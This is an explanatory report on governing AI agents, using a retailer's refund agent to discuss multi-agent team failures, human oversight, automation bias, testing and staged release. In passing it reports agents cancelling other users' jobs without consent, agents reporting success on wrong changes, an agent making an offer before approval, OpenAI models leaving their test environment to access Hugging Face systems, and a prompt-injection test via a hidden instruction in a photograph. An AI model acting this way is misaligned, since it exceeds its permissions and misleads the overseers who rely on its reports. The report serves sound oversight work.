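A gateway checks the actions agents take, so it cannot catch an agent that notices a problem and does nothing. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that this kind of failure is more common in teams than in single agents. They gave the same programming tasks to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight programmers that all used the same model.

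In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to do both, so the finished software showed which goal the agents had favoured.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by a team of agents than for software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and no more than about 5 points for two weaker models. But when the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap between team and single agent was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or assume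 that a more capable model will make the team safer.

The researchers attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to someone else. The programmers concentrated on their own parts. Teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they found it. Across all five models, the average gap on the sepsis task was 24 points. Controlling for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced it to 4.

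That result is a correlation, and it was weaker in the news task. The researchers also labelled the agents' behaviour using a model that had access to the outcome of each run. The model had to quote evidence for each label, but the outcome may still have influenced which evidence it selected.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several obvious remedies that did not work reliably. They had agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and gave them a group chat. They also told every programming agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The best remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. This brought teams close to the single agent's results in most cases, though on the news task it closed only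 part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

For the refund team, this suggests having one agent check the whole case before the payment request goes out. It would compare the complaint, the order and the proposed sum, and could send the case back to any specialist. An employee would still be accountable for the result.

The gaps may not be the same size for refunds, because the study covers only Claude models and its tasks forced a choice between safety and cost that many business tasks do not require.

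### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams shared a goal, but agents that work for different people may have different goals for the same budget or calendar. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator that served every user.

In one simulation, between four and 16 researchers needed computing jobs done overnight, but their shared budget could not cover them all. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%, and agents that could not communicate achieved 7%. As teams grew, a smaller share of agents ever acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, that share fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

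Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. A gateway could easily stop this by letting each agent change only its own user's jobs. However, runs with this interference usually achieved more overall, so a company that blocks it should also provide a legitimate way to decide whose job goes first. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the results of Claude teams of every size.

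Better instructions were sometimes enough without a coordinator. In a simulated clinic, agents for urgent patients often offered an alternative, such as a later appointment, when they should have found a place that day. The researchers told them not to offer urgent patients alternatives, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending a call. With these instructions, the success rate for Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%. Adding a coordinator instead raised it to 84%.

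This is consistent with the case for rules in code. The clinic's agents could book patients but lacked clear priorities, which a prompt can supply. In the group orders, the agent that checked out often had not seen the request, and a rule in the server fixed that more reliably than a prompt.

Shared budgets also need a rule set outside the agents, because if one agent holds back, the others can use what it leaves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of agents that draw on a fixed daily pool of credits. Each has reason to use as much as it needs, and when the pool runs out, all of them stop, including those that used little. If every shop's refund agent drew on the same daily budget, a busy shop could spend it all by noon. The gateway could prevent this by reserving part of the budget for each shop.

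Neither study traces how far one agent's mistake spreads through the others. Paliskara and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who found across 260 configurations that coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks, but one cannot tell from a drop in accuracy where the errors started. A company choosing between a sequence and a supervisor could test this itself by putting a wrong price into one agent's output and counting how many later agents repeat it and how many correct it.

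### Where the layer itself can fail

The layer controls only the agents that go through it, so it misses an unregistered agent that runs under an employee's login. For payments, the retailer can close this gap by storing the payment key only in the gateway. It is much harder to stop an unregistered agent from reading files that its user is allowed to read.

Agents can also communicate without sending each other messages. Raghav and colleagues point out that any folder, database or cache becomes a channel if one agent can write to it and another can read from it. They propose extending UPA to set rules for all of these channels, but have not tested the extension. The retailer could start with the places where agents that read customers' messages can leave text for agents that handle money.

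When work crosses several suppliers' platforms, each platform may hold only part of the record. For example, a complaint might start in one supplier's customer service product and end in another's accounting system. Dayos sells a platform called Hero that works on top of software from Oracle, SAP, Workday and Microsoft. A layer of this kind could keep the whole record in one place, but the company using it would depend on one more supplier.

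Central control also creates a single point of failure. If the gateway breaks down, the company must either block every action or let them all through unchecked. IMDA recommends refusing by default when the approval system fails. That suits refunds, since a customer can usually wait an hour. It would be dangerous at the gas terminal, where the agent must be able to stop a leaking transfer even if the policy engine is down. A default refusal should therefore exempt actions whose only effect is to make things safer.

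An attacker who takes over the gateway may gain access to everything behind it. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge this risk in their design, where the component that processes untrusted outside material would also hold the credentials for every external system. They would split it into one part that reads the material but has no credentials and another that has the credentials but runs only fixed code.

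Even then, a malicious instruction could survive in the first part's summary and reach every agent that later reads the file. An honest mistake can spread as widely. If someone types £500 instead of £50 into the central rule, the new limit applies to every refund agent at once, so changes to the rules need testing as much as changes to the agents do.

A company can also become dependent on the layer's supplier. Its rules may be in a format that only one product can read, and its logs may be hard to move. Raghav and colleagues present UPA as independent of any model or platform, but UPA has its own policy language, so a company that adopted it would still have to translate its rules if it switched to another product.

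The retailer can make it easier to switch products by keeping its own copy of the logs and a set of test cases with the correct decisions. A £35 refund to the original card should go through, an £80 damage claim should reach an employee, and a refund to a new card should fail. Running these cases on a replacement product will show whether it decides any of them differently before it handles real refunds.

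## Designing human oversight that catches errors

The retailer's gateway sends some refund claims, such as the £80 claim for a broken toaster, to an employee. This protects the retailer only if the employee notices when a claim is wrong. In experiments, people often miss such errors. How often they do depends partly on what they see, how long they have and how many harmless requests came before.

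### Four forms of oversight

A person can approve every action before the agent takes it, approve only certain actions, watch the agent and interrupt it, or check a sample of its work afterwards. The table applies each form of oversight to the refund agent.

| Form | What the employee sees | Time to act | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | One proposed step at a time, including each order search | As long as the agent waits, though a queue builds up | Bad steps that arrive after dozens of harmless ones |
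| Approval at chosen points | A finished proposal, such as an £80 payment, and its evidence | As long as the agent waits | Convincing proposals, and bad actions that nobody marked for approval |
| Live monitoring | A running feed of actions and alerts | Often seconds | Fast errors, and errors that look like normal work |
| Sampled audit | The full record of a closed case | Days, but the money has gone | Every error outside the sample |

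IMDA advises companies to require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and whenever an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Checking the agent's work partway through a task can also save time, because people can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 participants in which confirming the agent's work at intermediate points cut task time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

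Live monitoring is more demanding for the supervisor. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied scientists who test agents in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that a pause button is useless unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. The supervisor needs to know the system's limits, see its actions and have real control over it before the damage is done. A refund takes about a second, so nobody could interrupt one. The retailer would have to hold payments, for example for an hour, to give the supervisor time to intervene.

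Auditors have plenty of time to check an agent's work, but they depend on the record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) observed people using an agent that operates a web browser. In one food order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. An auditor checking a refund should therefore look at the payment system's entry rather than rely on the agent's summary. A model's visible reasoning is also not a dependable record of why it acted. Many companies may have little to audit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

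### Why people miss errors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the basic problem in industrial plants and cockpits. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to check the machine. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They also lose the skill they need to judge the machine's work, since they no longer do the job themselves.

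Alert fatigue and automation bias are different failures. People with alert fatigue stop looking closely because most alerts or requests turn out to be harmless, while people with automation bias may look closely and still give the system's answer too much weight. Cutting the number of requests should reduce fatigue, but it may have no effect on automation bias.

Medicine has some of the clearest experiments on automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

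*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave more protection. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI flagged a false finding, inexperienced readers rated 63% "unremarkable" without AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

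The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors larger. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right. But the experts may have been harder to sway because they had made their own estimates before seeing the AI's.

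Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias among trained staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias weak or absent in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Much of the stronger evidence came from online workers who had good reason to hurry and were judging unfamiliar matters, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. However, Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias even in their own field.

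People supervising agents show the same weakness. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

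Participants were more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after the failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a reviewer who has just caught a bad refund may be no more careful than usual a few claims later.

### How often people accept agents' requests

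Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is what alert fatigue would produce.

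An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. For this kind of error, adding human approval to the check would have raised that share only to 89.6%, because people stopped just six commands that the check would have allowed.

This result calls for caution because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and because Anthropic published it to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users with different habits may choose different settings, and the figures exclude unflagged sessions.

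Fatigue only partly explains why people approve actions they should reject. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. For another group, a model handled eight legitimate actions itself and referred the other ten, including all seven bad ones. This group still approved 46% of the bad actions, despite having fewer requests to review.

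The last group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They could have blocked whole categories, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that call, participants who had to approve each action let through 32% of the rest. About a third of these participants also allowed the assistant to read their bank transactions, which is harder to defend.

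People who check one part of an agent's work carefully do not necessarily check other parts carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do so than those who knew of none (70% against 43%), even after the researchers controlled for how much they used agents. These are self-reports, but they make it doubtful that a training session about risks would reduce this much by itself.

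### What poor detection does to the refund limit

In the earlier example, where a review cost £2 and 1% of refunds were wrong, review was worth its cost above about £286 if reviewers caught 70% of errors. If they catch only 10%, the threshold becomes:

£2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = £2,000

The retailer can also give a claim to an employee from the start, which costs £8 and leads to an error in 0.1% of cases. If reviewers catch 10% of the agent's errors, review is never the cheapest arrangement, whatever the size of the refund. The agent should handle refunds of up to about £889 alone, and an employee should handle anything larger. At £889, either of those options costs about £8.89 per claim, including expected losses, while having an employee review the agent's proposal costs about £10.

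With these figures, review is never the cheapest choice once the detection rate drops below about 22%. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but that rate is little guide to how well a retailer's staff would spot a forged photograph. The retailer has to measure its own reviewers before it can tell whether its approval step is worth having.

### Making requests easier to judge

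Tencent tries to save its engineers' attention for risky actions. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, requires approval before editing files, running shell commands or using the network. Approval for a shell command can be permanent for that project or command, but suspicious variants need new approval because allowing them automatically would be dangerous. Teams can loosen the settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems.

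When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains it in plain language. In IMDA's example of a database backup, the explanation describes the compressed file, where it will go and the operation as read-only. This is far easier to follow than the command but slightly misleading, because although the database does not change, the command creates a second copy of everything in it. If the database held customers' addresses, that copy would be the main risk. A good explanation should describe what will be different afterwards. For a refund, it might state that £80 will go to the original card and that the retailer probably can't get it back.

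Explanations can also make bad proposals more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI assistance raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 71% to 83%. When the AI's advice came with a supporting citation, the physicians adopted correct advice more often (77%, up from 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35%, down from 92%). They seem to have treated the citation as a reason to agree, whether or not the advice was right.

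Better displays may have a similar drawback. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 of a standard deviation more confident than before that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but a company should not assume that a display its reviewers like also helps them catch more errors.

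Showing reviewers evidence they can check seems safer than showing them an argument for the agent's conclusion. For the toaster claim, that means the photograph, the price paid and the customer's earlier refunds. For expensive claims, the form could hide the agent's proposed amount until the reviewer enters their own, much as the pathologists made their own estimate first. IMDA suggests asking for a written justification before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action. Both steps take time, so they suit a handful of cases a day.

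X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. Its agents score candidates and explain the ranking, and recruiters can override them. X0PA trains recruiters to look for cases the agents are known to handle badly, such as unusual career paths and candidates with little data on record.

Training on specific failures is probably more useful than a general warning to be careful. But recruiters see the score before they form an opinion, which invites automation bias. They may also never see the worst errors. If 500 people apply and a recruiter reads the top 20, nobody will notice an excellent candidate in 300th place. X0PA's customers could have recruiters read some low-ranked applications with the scores hidden. IMDA gives no figures on how often recruiters override the agents or whether they are right to.

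Reviewers also need to keep their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), argues that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and proposes remedies including rotating staff and giving them regular practice. Much of the supporting research concerns older automation or chatbots, so nobody knows how quickly a refund reviewer's skills would decline. But practice takes little time. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, and the retailer could have every reviewer settle ten claims a day without the agent.

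### Telling a good agent from an inattentive reviewer

IMDA recommends tracking the override rate, the share of an agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change, and warns that a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. It may also mean that the agent makes few errors. If reviewers never reject or change a correct proposal, the override rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' detection rate, so different combinations of the two can produce the same override rate. The table shows two invented cases, each with 1,000 proposed refunds.

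| | Good agent, attentive reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds proposed | 10 | 70 |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 10% |
| Refunds rejected | 7 | 7 |
| Override rate | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Wrong refunds paid | 3 | 63 |

A manager who saw only the override rate might give both agents more autonomy.

Response time adds some evidence about whether a reviewer paid attention. An employee who approves a damage claim in two seconds has not studied the photograph. A slow approval is weaker evidence, because the employee may have been doing something else. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though fixing the defect may account for some of the difference. Those who dealt with the defect also spent more of that time not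 typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured attention by counting clicks could easily rate less attentive reviewers as more attentive.

IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This works only if most of the colleagues are paying attention.

Planting errors tests the reviewer more directly. The retailer adds invented claims with known faults to the queue, blocks any payment on them, and counts how many the reviewer rejects. If it plants 50, an attentive reviewer might catch 35 and an inattentive one five. Allowing for chance, the 95% confidence intervals for their detection rates would be roughly 56–81% and 4–21%, so the retailer could tell the two apart.

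The retailer could then work out the agent's error rate by dividing the override rate by the detection rate. For the attentive reviewer, 0.7% ÷ 0.7 gives 1%, and for the inattentive one, 0.7% ÷ 0.1 gives 7%. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. An obvious error, such as a £3,500 refund for a kettle, would inflate every reviewer's detection rate, so the retailer should base its tests on mistakes the agent has actually made.

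Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. If planted errors were common, reviewers might recheck everything and lose the benefit of the agent. They could also become more vigilant during the test than they normally are. Planting one error in every few hundred claims should limit both effects. The retailer should also tell reviewers that tests happen and show them their results, so they don't blame the agent for errors it never made.

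The feedback may be useful in itself. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain part of the increase, since the study had no comparison group without feedback.

### Whether people should approve every action

Anthropic argued in February that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It considered a person's ability to monitor the agent and intervene when necessary more important. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) put more weight on approval in a July statement, after OpenAI's models left their test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. It called for clear approval points for higher-risk activities, along with monitoring and ways to halt agents and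 reverse their actions.

These positions are closer than they seem. The Directorate does not ask for approval of every action, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

There is a strong case against requiring approval for every action in long sessions, because Anthropic's testers rarely caught a dangerous command after 50 requests. Frequent requests also lead people to avoid the control altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. For short tasks, approving every action looks better. In Yan's simulation, it blocked 60% of the unrequested actions while users' own rules blocked 40%, so reducing the number of requests does not necessarily make people safer.

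There is less evidence that intervention works. Anthropic's usage records show that experienced users interrupt more often, but not whether those interruptions prevent harm. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People have no reason to interrupt if a defect is hidden. If an action is instant and irreversible, they can only intervene beforehand, which amounts to an approval point.

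For refunds, the gateway should check every payment against its rules. Employees should decide whether to approve the few that are large or unusual, and audit a sample of the rest. If tests with planted errors show that reviewers catch only 10% of bad claims, the retailer will pay the other 90% despite human review, and it should stop letting the agent handle large claims.

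## Testing agents and releasing them in stages

Reviewers who miss most errors cannot make up for an agent that makes many, so a company needs to learn its agent's error rate before customers do. Testing gives an estimate, and a staged release then checks that estimate on real work while the possible losses are still small.

### What to test

Testers, like auditors, have to check the payment record as well as the agent's account of what it did. IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow, including tool calls, in an environment as close to the live one as is safe. The table applies IMDA's list of tests to the refund agent and adds a test with a hostile customer.

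| Ability | Test case | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | A £35 kettle arrives cracked | The payment system shows one £35 refund to the original card, and no other record has changed |
| Following policy | The customer bought the kettle at 20% off | It refunds £28, the price paid |
| Choosing tools and inputs | The customer has ordered two kettles | It finds out which one is cracked before paying |
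| Asking for approval | A customer with an £80 claim demands an answer now | It sends the claim to an employee and promises nothing |
| Coping with faults | The payment goes through, but the confirmation never arrives | It checks for the payment before trying again |
| Resisting attack | A photograph contains a hidden instruction to pay £500 | It assesses the damage and ignores the instruction |

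The approval test matters even if the retailer has a gateway, because a gateway can block an unapproved payment but not an unapproved promise. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a day's work in simulated organisations where other AI agents played their colleagues. In one task, the agent schedules programmes for a television station and must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent tested, made the offer too early in two out of three runs. In one of those runs, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

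Across all the models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks that were hard for technical reasons, but only 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness. More reasoning reduced failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. A test set therefore needs many cases in which the agent should wait, ask or refuse. If the retailer tested only valid claims, an agent that paid every claim would pass every test.

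Testing how agents handle faults is just as important. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, and graded each attempt by the state of the company's records afterwards. On average, about 80% of a model's failures involved poor recovery from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent made a change to a record that went through but was wrong, in some cases while reporting success. A test payment system that never times out would hide many of these problems.

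The simulated users in that benchmark were cooperative, so its scores provide little evidence of how agents handle attackers. IMDA describes two tests that included hostile or probing requests. Google and several Singapore agencies built a malicious chatbot to see whether a web-browsing agent would obey it, and the agent sometimes visited web addresses the chatbot supplied. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested whether an agent at the property company CDL would leak data between departments. Knovel logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions, such as a property employee's query about a hotel's revenue. The retailer could similarly have test customers try to get information about other people's orders over several messages.

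### The arithmetic of repeated success

If an agent handles a particular claim correctly with probability *ρ* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it gets all *k* attempts right with probability *ρ*^*k*. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of getting eight in a row right.

Researchers call this measure pass^k. The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which suits work where someone can discard the failures. It doesn't suit an agent that pays a retailer's customers, because the retailer can't discard a payment to the wrong person.

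The same calculation works for the steps within a task. If an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes all 50 correctly in about 61% of cases. This is a rough guide, because the steps are not really independent. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will finish more tasks, and one that becomes less accurate as a task gets longer will finish fewer.

An average success rate can also hide how predictable an agent is. One agent might have a 90% chance of getting any claim right, while another is always right on nine of ten equally common kinds of claim and always wrong on the tenth. Both average 90%, but if each claim is repeated eight times, the first agent gets every attempt right on 43% of claims and the second on 90%. The second is much easier to govern because the retailer can send the tenth kind of claim to an employee. To tell such agents apart,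 testers have to repeat each task and calculate pass^k for each one before averaging, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

### How consistent agents are on business tasks

The table shows how far an agent's success rate falls when it has to succeed on every attempt. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the oldest result in the table, which comes from τ-bench, the 2024 benchmark that introduced pass^k.

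| Benchmark | Agent | Right on one try | Right on every repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues, 100 workplace tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 50.0% (3 repeats) |
| Li and colleagues, 507 business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 repeats) |
| The same 507 tasks | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 repeats) |
| The same 507 tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 repeats) |
| τ-bench retail tasks (2024) | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (8 repeats) |

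The result for Claude Opus 5 is better than it looks, because it got all 20 attempts right on 47.5% of the tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only 0.03% of them, so there must be many tasks that it almost always gets right. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so it is much harder to predict which work it can be trusted with.

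Results also vary with the type of business. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 81% of attempts at retail tasks but only 50% at travel bookings, while the older GPT-5.4 succeeded on 68% of the travel bookings. A retailer choosing a model should give little weight to an overall ranking and test the models on its own claims.

The benchmark by Barres and colleagues probably understates how well agents do ordinary work, because it includes only tasks that at least one of four models failed during development. The tasks are also hard for people. When 54 professionals did the same workdays, the average agent did better than they did on everything except discretion. An imperfect agent may still be as good as the employees it would replace, and the retailer can check by giving both the same claims.

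*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that newer, more capable models are not necessarily more reliable. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and the severity of its consequences. According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, safety and the match between agents' confidence and their success have improved noticeably, but consistency has improved little.

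### What a clean test can show

The retailer might want evidence that its agent goes wrong less than once in 1,000 claims. If the true failure rate is *p*, the agent gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, which is where the earlier 3/*n* rule comes from:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a robot's failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, and 5.8% after 50. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

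Even a good agent will often fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If the retailer allows one failure, it needs about 4,750 trials. It should choose between these rules before testing starts, or its developers may keep testing until the agent passes by luck. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them in a single score.

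The formula also assumes that each trial adds fresh information. Running 30 claims 100 times each produces 3,000 trials, but they cover only 30 claims. For *M* different tasks with *N* repeats of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as:

Variance = (*τ*² + *q*/*N*) / *M*

Here *τ*² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and *q* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More repeats reduce only *q*/*N*, while more tasks reduce the whole expression. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 repeats, treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

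Running more trials doesn't make up for unrepresentative tasks, such as last year's claims if fraudsters have since changed their methods. Errors can also be correlated, as with the faulty policy update described earlier, so 3,000 trials under one version of the refund policy don't measure how the agent will perform under the next.

Suppliers' claims of a perfect record need the same scrutiny. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% failure rate may not even mean zero failures if the report leaves out the number of trials and the rounding method.

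### How agents pass tests and then fail customers

Plumb reported that, among VentureBeat's August 2026 respondents whose organisations test before deployment, 61% had seen an AI agent or feature pass those tests and then fail customers in the previous 12 months.

This is weaker evidence against testing than it seems. The question covers everything a company released in a year and counts failures of any severity. If a company releases ten features and each has a 9% chance of failing a customer, the chance of at least one failure is 61%. The survey also has no comparison with companies that release agents untested, which presumably do worse. But the survey shows that passing a test is not enough to justify leaving an agent unsupervised.

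One reason is that companies run too few tests. Suppose the refund agent gets 0.2% of claims wrong. It still has a 37% chance of handling 500 test claims without an error. At 1,000 claims a day, it will make about two mistakes daily.

Another problem is that the tests differ from real work. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), reporting on an earlier survey of 157 enterprises, identifies unrealistic tests as a bigger problem than tests that cover too little. For example, employees who invent test complaints tend to write tidy ones, while a real customer may send one angry message that raises several problems and includes a blurred photograph.

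The tests may also have been marked wrongly. Many companies use a model to grade an agent's work, but when Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade runs without the checks written for each task, four of them missed more than half of the failed runs. A specific question that ordinary code can answer, such as "Did exactly £28 go to the original card?", is therefore better for automated grading than "Did the agent handle this well?"

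An agent may pass a test once by luck. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once over five runs, but only 12 of those every time. A company that tested each task once could have approved the agent for work it does correctly only some of the time.

### Releasing an agent in stages

The best way to make tests realistic is to use real claims, and the retailer can do this before the agent pays anyone. In shadow mode, the agent processes live claims and the system records its proposed actions without carrying them out, while employees settle the claims as usual. Someone then examines each case where the agent and the employee disagreed. Sometimes the employee will have been wrong. Shadow mode can't show how customers would answer the agent's questions or how fraudsters would adapt to the agent.

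After that, the retailer can widen the release by customer group, type of claim and size of payment. The limits in this plan are invented:

| Stage | Customers | Claims | Largest payment | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | All | All | None | £0 |
| 1 | One shop | Missing parcels | £20 | £500 |
| 2 | All shops | Missing parcels | £20 | £2,000 |
| 3 | All shops | Missing parcels | £200 | £5,000 |
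| 4 | All shops | Missing parcels and damage | £200, or £50 for damage | £8,000 |

Apart from the cap, each stage after the first changes only one thing, so if errors rise, the retailer has a good idea why. A stage should last for a set number of claims, not weeks. A fault that affects 1% of claims has a 63% chance of appearing within 100 claims and a 95% chance within 300. Someone also has to notice it, and customers rarely complain about being paid too much, so employees should check every payment in the early stages.

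Payment size is the easiest limit to raise and the riskiest. Thousands of correct £20 refunds are weak evidence that the agent will handle £200 refunds correctly, because larger refunds attract more fraud. When the retailer raises the limit, it should check the first larger payments as closely as it checked the first small ones.

GovTech, which develops Singapore's digital government services, released coding agents in stages, with limits on users, tools and systems. According to IMDA, GovTech introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026. At first, only GovTech employees could use them. The agents could work only on non-critical systems with lower levels of data access, and could not connect to outside tools through MCP servers.

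Meanwhile, GovTech built the controls needed for a wider release. It set up central logging, tried out a way for developers to reach approved MCP servers from an isolated environment, and had testers attack the safeguards. The second phase was beginning when IMDA published the case in May 2026. It extends the agents to developers in other agencies and then to outside contractors. GovTech's own developers get the approved MCP servers first, starting with the one for the design tool Figma.

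The first phase also exposed problems with the controls. Developers found the isolated environment cumbersome, so GovTech replaced it with a simpler one. GovTech also let agents run some commands in a sandbox without approval, so that people would have fewer requests to judge. Such problems are much easier to fix while only one agency's developers are using the agents than after a government-wide release.

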